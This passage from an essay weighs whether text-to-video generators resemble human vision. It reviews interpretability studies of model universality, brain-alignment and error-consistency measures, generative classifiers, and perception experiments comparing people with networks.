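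In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined the networks that Zhong's team had published. They studied all the units belonging to one circle together, rather than interpreting units one at a time. In both the supposed Clock and the Pizza, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the first layer of units after attention, and the activity formed the disc of midpoints expected of a Pizza. The Clock network also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to distinguish a Pizza. They concluded that both kinds of network use the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

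Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends heavily on how they are described. In one comparison by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a network that received the two numbers side by side had four-dimensional activity that formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They place the torus and the disc in the same family, which is reasonable because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. However, the torus keeps the two numbers separate and the disc does not, so someone interested in what the network can still recover about each number would call them different.

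A similar problem affects features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on nine copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, that differed only in their random starting points. The features looked almost the same across copies by the usual measure, but an autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activity less accurately than predicting the average activity every time.

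After one rotation per pair of models, the autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of the variation, almost as much as on its own model. The copies were like maps of the same town with different directions at the top. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it can line up two such maps but can't make a map of one town fit another. Yamins and Nayebi's theory allows for this difference in orientation. In a transformer, it requires a unit-by-unit match inside the attention and feedforward parts, but not in the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results, which is where McCann looked.

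McCann's result is good evidence for universality among small models with the same design and training data. It also shows that features failing to transfer directly between two models is poor evidence that the models use different mechanisms. Before concluding that two video generators represent motion differently, for instance, researchers should check whether a probe from one works on the other after a rotation.

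### The same content in different places

Models with different designs can handle one aspect of a task similarly and others differently. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust. For a concept such as the "for" loop, Wilam found the units that were active in every example, then excluded those that were also active when the word "for" appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The share that remained measures how much of the circuitry is specific to the concept.

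The two models ranked the concepts similarly by this measure, with correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the circuitry was most specific around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Model depth doesn't explain this gap, since Qwen has 28 layers and DeepSeek has 32. The circuits also built up differently. For some Python keywords, Qwen had a burst of activity in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's circuits were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12.

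Wilam concluded that universality holds for content but not for location or organisation. The agreement on content may be less impressive than it sounds, because it concerns how much circuitry each concept gets, not what the circuitry does. Wilam also found that this amount depends on how ambiguous the keyword is, and any competent model would have to handle that ambiguity because it is part of the programming language. The differences in location and organisation matter more for the structural conclusion, since a mechanism includes the organisation of its parts.

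Comparing layers and units still doesn't establish whether two models follow the same procedure. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test this without first identifying the procedure. They make many variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task. Then they check whether the activity of a variant of model A is closer to that of another variant of A or to that of a variant of B, and do the same starting from B. If the two models work in the same way, neither should be consistently closer, and the score is close to 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, the score is 0.

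The first test used networks whose procedures were already known. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sorted the list and checked the result, and the other two looked for duplicates by counting. Each program was turned into 100 different networks, all more than 96 per cent accurate. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the method could distinguish procedures that accuracy could not.

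They also applied it to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits for this task. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. Both families are transformers that learned to predict text, and both can do this simple task, but they seem to do it by different procedures.

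The same method could test premise 4 on open video generators such as Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX. Researchers would first have to find the parts of each network that matter for one function, such as tracking which surface is in front, because the method alters only the other parts. A score near zero would suggest that even two networks trained to generate video can perform the function by different procedures. Including a person in the comparison would be much harder, because researchers can't make a hundred variants of someone's visual cortex without disrupting the function.

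## How closely machine vision resembles human vision

Researchers can't make a hundred variants of someone's visual cortex, so they compare people with networks in cruder ways. They scan people's brains while the people watch videos, show a network the same videos, and check whether the network's activity predicts the brain's. They also have people and networks identify the same pictures and check whether both get the same ones wrong. Most of this work concerns networks that recognise objects, but researchers have also compared image and video generators with people.

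### Edge detectors

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar or an edge at a particular angle. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote a program that learned to describe small patches of nature photographs with as few active elements as possible. Most of the elements it learned looked like edges at particular angles. AlexNet, a 2012 network trained only to name the object in a photograph, also learned filters in its first layer that respond to edges at particular angles.

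Bosch and colleagues note that people, mice and various models all have edge detectors like these, and that the standard explanation is that they are the best way to break down natural images when energy is limited. This is good evidence for premise 4, that few mechanisms are feasible, for the first step of vision. But the explanation depends on the structure of photographs, so it doesn't imply that later steps are alike.

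It is also unclear where a text-to-video system would have such filters. The autoencoder might well learn them, since it takes in pixels. The denoiser receives only the compressed latent, which is quite unlike the pattern of light on the retina.

### Predicting brain activity

Researchers can compare later steps using regression, which works much like a probe. They use the network's activity to predict the response of a small patch of cortex, as measured by a brain scanner, rather than a ball's speed. A person's response to the same clip varies between viewings, so researchers often divide the prediction score by the highest score that this noise allows.

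Another method compares patterns of similarity and needs no fitted weights. Suppose the clips show a running dog, a running cat and a waterfall. If a brain area and a layer of a network both respond similarly to the two animals and differently to the waterfall, their patterns are similar, even though the brain data are scanner readings and the network data are numbers in a computer. Researchers calculate how much the responses to the two clips in each pair differ, once for the brain and once for the network, and correlate the two sets of differences. With 102 clips, there are 5,151 pairs.

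Neither method shows how a system arrived at its responses. If all the animals in the clips are furry and all the vehicles are shiny, a network that sorts by texture will have much the same pattern of similarity as a brain area that sorts by shape.

Very different networks get similar scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with scans of ten people who had watched about 1,100 three-second clips. V-JEPA 2 scored highest overall on both measures. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and a network trained to reconstruct 3D scenes were also among the best. On regression, the top networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every area. This does not show that V-JEPA 2 is more like a person's brain than another person's brain is, because the other person's scan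 is noisy, which lowers the standard the networks have to meet, and regression is flexible enough to find useful information in many kinds of network.

Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Each brain area resembles some areas more than others, and this profile of similarities is much the same from person to person. A layer that works like the first visual area, V1, should have V1's profile, so it should not predict later areas as well as it predicts V1. No network matched people's profiles as closely as people matched each other, and V-JEPA 2 did poorly for most areas despite its high scores on the ordinary measures.

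None of those 47 networks was a text-to-video generator. Bang, Chung and Kim (2026), in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, used the same brain scans to study Helios, a version of the larger Wan 2.1 fine-tuned to generate video in time order. They gave Helios each three-second clip, had it generate the next second, and used regression to predict brain activity from the patches for that new second. The average score across the visual cortex was 0.334, where 1 would be perfect after allowing for noise. The original Wan, denoising the clip that people had watched, scored 0.301. Both models scored 0.240 in V1. The gap was largest in a group of areas that includes the main motion areas, where Helios scored 0.436 and Wan 0.363.

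Bang and colleagues suggest that the visual cortex, like Helios, may be predicting what comes next. But Helios's best score came at the first denoising step, when the patches for the next second were almost pure noise. Anything those patches contained about the clip must have come from the three seconds Helios had already received, so the match could reflect a good summary of those seconds instead of a prediction. Bang and colleagues also found that video encoders trained without labels matched the visual cortex better than Helios did, although the gap narrowed in higher areas. A network can therefore score highly without generating video, and a high regression score is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

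### Comparing errors

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring error consistency, usually written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is 80 per cent accurate. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

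Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers one would have copied from the other if the rest were answered independently. Someone who copied half the answers would agree on all of those and on 68 per cent of the rest, giving 84 per cent agreement overall.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to sixteen networks trained to recognise objects, using outlines, silhouettes, and pictures in which shape and texture conflict. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. κ between networks and people was close to zero for the outlines and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

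A high κ can't prove that two observers use the same method, because weakly equivalent systems can use different procedures. But Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary for a shared method, so a κ of zero would rule out a shared method. This inference holds only if the errors come from the method. Two people who see in exactly the same way but sometimes blink or press the wrong button will make those mistakes on different pictures.

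The measure also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a dog for a cat and a network mistakes it for a teapot, they count as agreeing.

Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can go. If a person is right on 80 per cent of pictures and a network on 95 per cent, they can agree on at most 85 per cent, which happens when the network fails only on pictures that the person also gets wrong. Chance agreement is 77 per cent, so κ can't exceed 0.35. If the network were perfect, κ would be zero for any person who makes mistakes.

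Klein and colleagues also found that estimates of κ are imprecise. Even with 400 pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval can span 0.2, roughly the size of the gap that an influential benchmark had reported between people and machines. When they reanalysed the benchmark's data, that gap remained, but many differences between networks were not statistically significant.

These limits matter for *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), in which Athreya and Malladi tested 45 vision models, none of them a video generator. On 80 silhouettes, 34 of the models were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of those 34 made errors as consistent with people's as people's were with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Athreya and Malladi conclude that accuracy and human-likeness are different properties. They are probably right, but a model that beats people on accuracy can't reach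 the highest values of κ, so some of the shortfall may only reflect fewer mistakes. Their other tasks avoid this problem. The image encoder that best matched people's judgements of which colours belong together was middling at picking the odd one out of three objects, so a match on one task does not show that a network generally sees like a person.

Models can also agree poorly with people on unambiguous pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), four models agreed with people on only 45 to 55 per cent of the images that all participants had categorized the same way, about the level expected by chance (50 per cent).

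### Image generators as classifiers

Researchers can use an image generator as a classifier by checking which caption best helps it remove noise from a picture. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) did this with the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and used a similar test for Parti, which is not a diffusion model. They compared the generators with 90 people on 17 sets of difficult pictures.

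One set contained pictures such as a dog with the texture of clocks. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96 per cent of the time. Imagen chose the shape 99 per cent of the time, Stable Diffusion 93 and Parti 92. ResNet-50, a standard recognition network, chose the shape only 21 per cent of the time.

Jaini and colleagues then showed how such a preference can arise. They trained and tested a ResNet-50 on pictures with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove. Its preference for shape rose from 21 to 78 per cent, presumably because noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines. But its error consistency with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18. Its accuracy also fell, which may explain part of that drop, but the network had clearly acquired a human-like preference without making more human-like errors.

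People don't learn to see by removing artificial noise, so they probably prefer shape for a different reason, though the two reasons might be related. Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that newborns benefit from their blurry eyesight because it trains them to combine information over larger areas.

Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest any model had reached at the time, while Stable Diffusion scored 0.26 and Parti 0.23. People were still substantially more consistent with one another than any of the models was with people. All three generators were also much worse than people at recognising rotated pictures, and they had trouble generating upside-down ones.

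The evidence about illusions is more anecdotal. When given the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, the generators turned it into a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, depending on the caption, just as people see it. Jaini and colleagues showed this for four pictures. The duck-rabbit is so well known that it was probably in the generators' training data with a caption that named both animals.

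Jaini and colleagues think that the brain probably implements vision differently from the models, and that it may or may not end up with similar representations.

### What looks wrong to people and to generators

The Thatcher illusion is made by turning the eyes and mouth of a face upside down. The change looks grotesque when the face is upright but is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) tested whether 25 image and video generators, including versions of Wan 2.1, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, show the same effect.

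Fukiage added noise to the original and altered versions of each face and measured how much worse each generator was at denoising the altered one. People rated how natural the same pictures looked. On a common scale, the change made upright faces worse by 2.73 for people and 2.44 for the five generators that best matched them. For upside-down faces, the figures were 1.09 and 0.91. (The video generators received each picture as a short clip in which nothing moved.)

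A second experiment used computer-made scenes with incorrect shadows, reflections or lighting. People noticed a wrongly turned shadow when the object had a distinctive outline, like a teapot, but tolerated it when the outline gave fewer clues. The generators showed the same pattern. The larger Wan 2.1 correlated most strongly with people's ratings across these scenes, at 0.64. Reflections with the wrong colour were an exception, as they bothered people a great deal but affected the generators much less.

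This is some of the best evidence so far for premise 3, that a generator's subtasks are comparable to functions of human perception, because it shows that generators and people tolerate some of the same mistakes, whereas a physics engine would reject every wrong shadow. This is much weaker evidence that generators and people use similar mechanisms. Upside-down faces are rare in both photographs and daily life, so any system that learns what faces usually look like might be less sensitive to changes in an upside-down one.

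The comparison also works only for pairs of matched pictures. The generators' errors on single pictures had little relation to how natural people found those pictures, and removing a shadow could make a scene easier to denoise while making it physically impossible. Denoising error therefore isn't a general measure of what looks natural to people.

### The dispute over benchmarks

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, published by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues in 2023, disputed the common claim that neural networks are the best models of human vision. Supporters cited the networks' accuracy and their success at predicting human errors and brain activity on large sets of pictures. Bowers and colleagues objected that these benchmarks don't test which features produce the match, so a network can score well while having little in common with human vision. They also argued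 that the networks explained almost none of the findings from psychology experiments, which change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis.

The journal published the article with many replies. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues complained that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model, and said researchers could add the missing experiments to the shared benchmarks. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the approach. Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos rejected both hype and pessimism, and pointed out that networks were improving quickly. Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre largely agreed with the criticism and thought the problem was getting worse, because larger and more accurate networks relied on strategies less like human ones.

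Most of these replies defend neural networks as a research method, which is compatible with what Bowers and colleagues say about evidence. A high benchmark score doesn't show that an existing network shares our mechanisms, even if some future network turns out to be an excellent model of human vision. In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that neural networks will be important for modelling vision, but maintained that many claims about their similarity to people are unjustified. Some later work has moved in the direction they wanted, such as Fukiage's experiments, which alter a single feature and measure the effect on both people and networks.

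### Grid cells and design choices

A resemblance can also come from the researchers' own choices. Grid cells are neurons that help an animal keep track of where it is. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Several groups reported that networks developed similar units when trained to calculate position from speed and direction. This seemed to strongly support premise 4, since the networks had not been explicitly trained to produce a triangular pattern.

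Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in 2022 after training thousands of such networks with different settings. Most of the networks learned to track their position, but few developed grid-like units. These units appeared mainly when the researchers chose a particular form for the network's target outputs, including how wide each output's response was. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the pattern resulted more from these choices than from the task.

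Ben Sorscher and colleagues, including Yamins and Aran Nayebi, replied that an earlier theory had already predicted which settings would produce grid cells. They argued that the pattern appears reliably under the right conditions, which many of the failed networks didn't meet. This reply defends the theory fairly well. But if grid cells depend on conditions beyond the task itself, inferring them from an animal's success at the task also requires evidence that its brain meets those conditions.

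Video generators are less exposed to this problem because engineers design them to make good clips, not to resemble the brain. But researchers still make choices when they compare one with a brain. Bang and colleagues could choose from 2,000 combinations of 50 denoising steps and 40 layers in Helios. They sensibly chose using one set of clips and reported the score on another.

### The same error with a different cause

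In one experiment, people counted how often a team passed a basketball, and about half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. It also affects experts. When researchers put a small picture of a gorilla into lung scans, 83 per cent of radiologists looking for nodules didn't report it.

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) found a similar effect in models that describe pictures in words. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models to count the pairs of ribs. While counting, GPT-4o never mentioned the star, although it reported it in nearly every image when asked to describe everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the star in 54 per cent of the images while counting.

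Psychologists usually explain the human error by limited attention, which counting uses up. Shin attributes the models' error to the instruction, which narrows what they report. The models mention the star when asked to describe everything, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because people also see the gorilla when they know to look for it. A better test used written descriptions of scans that mentioned both a nodule and a life-threatening problem. When the models had to answer one question about the nodule, they almost stopped reporting the other problem. If limited capacity were the cause, more questions should have made this worse or left it unchanged. Instead, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked three questions, it gave longer answers and mentioned the life-threatening problem 88 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's models still never mentioned it.

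Shin did not examine the models' internal activity. A probe could show whether a model registers the star while it counts ribs, which would help distinguish failing to notice the star from failing to report it. If Shin's explanation is right, a person and a machine can make the same error for unrelated reasons. Shared errors would then still be evidence that two systems do comparable things, but much weaker evidence that they do them in the same way.

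### Known differences and the levels they affect

Some differences between a video generator and the human visual system are obvious from their design. They affect different levels of Marr's scheme, so they don't all count equally against the structural conclusion.

| | Human vision | Text-to-video denoiser | Level most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | Sharp only near the centre of gaze, which jumps several times a second | Receives every part of the frame in equal detail | Algorithmic |
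| Feedback | Later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones | Each pass runs in one direction, and its result goes into the next pass | Algorithmic |
| Action | Guides movement and learns from its results | Takes no action in the scene | Computational |
| Time | Can use only what has already happened | Often works on the whole clip at once, many times over | Computational and algorithmic |
| Material | Neurons | Computer chips | Implementation |

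Eye movements matter much more than the difference in material, because they change the problem that vision has to solve. According to Bosch and colleagues, the brain would have to be about ten times as large to process the whole view as sharply as the centre. So it has to choose where to look and combine a series of glimpses, which a denoiser never has to do. The brain scans that Bang and colleagues and Höfling and colleagues used can't show this difference, because the participants kept their eyes fixed on the centre of a small video.

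In the still picture called Rotating Snakes, coloured coils seem to turn, partly because the eyes make tiny movements even when someone tries to hold them still. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (2026), some models built on findings about how the brain detects motion responded as people do under certain conditions, but conventional deep networks did not. Researchers could try the same test on a video generator by giving it a clip of the still picture and using a probe for motion. If the probe detected motion in the coils but not in a similar picture that looks still to people, that would be better evidence of a procedure shared with human vision than another high benchmark score, because the mistake would be hard to explain by the content of the generator's training videos.

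Feedback is harder to assess. A denoiser's repeated passes also form a loop, but each pass sends only the half-formed clip to the next, while the brain's later areas send their own signals back within a fraction of a second. Adding loops doesn't necessarily make a network more human. Geirhos and colleagues tested CORnet-S, a network with internal loops that its developers considered the best model of the brain's object-recognition pathway, and found that its errors were much like those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

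Constantin Rothkopf and colleagues argued, in another reply to Bowers, that the debate neglected action. People move their heads to judge depth, and they find out whether they judged it correctly when they reach for a cup. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a small carriage and saw much the same things. The kittens that rode didn't learn to avoid a visible drop until they had been free to move about. A video generator learns entirely from recordings, like the kitten in the carriage, yet probes can read depth from its activity. The generator may therefore estimate depth without having learned to do so the way animals do, and without the connection to movement that depth perception has in them.

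The difference in time order depends on the generator. Helios produces video in sequence, as do CausVid and Self-Forcing, two fine-tuned versions of the smaller Wan 2.1. These systems can't use later footage to decide what happens earlier, so they are closer to human vision in this respect than the models they were fine-tuned from. Both kinds of generator can produce convincing clips, so someone who has only the finished clip may not be able to tell whether the system made it in order or all at once.
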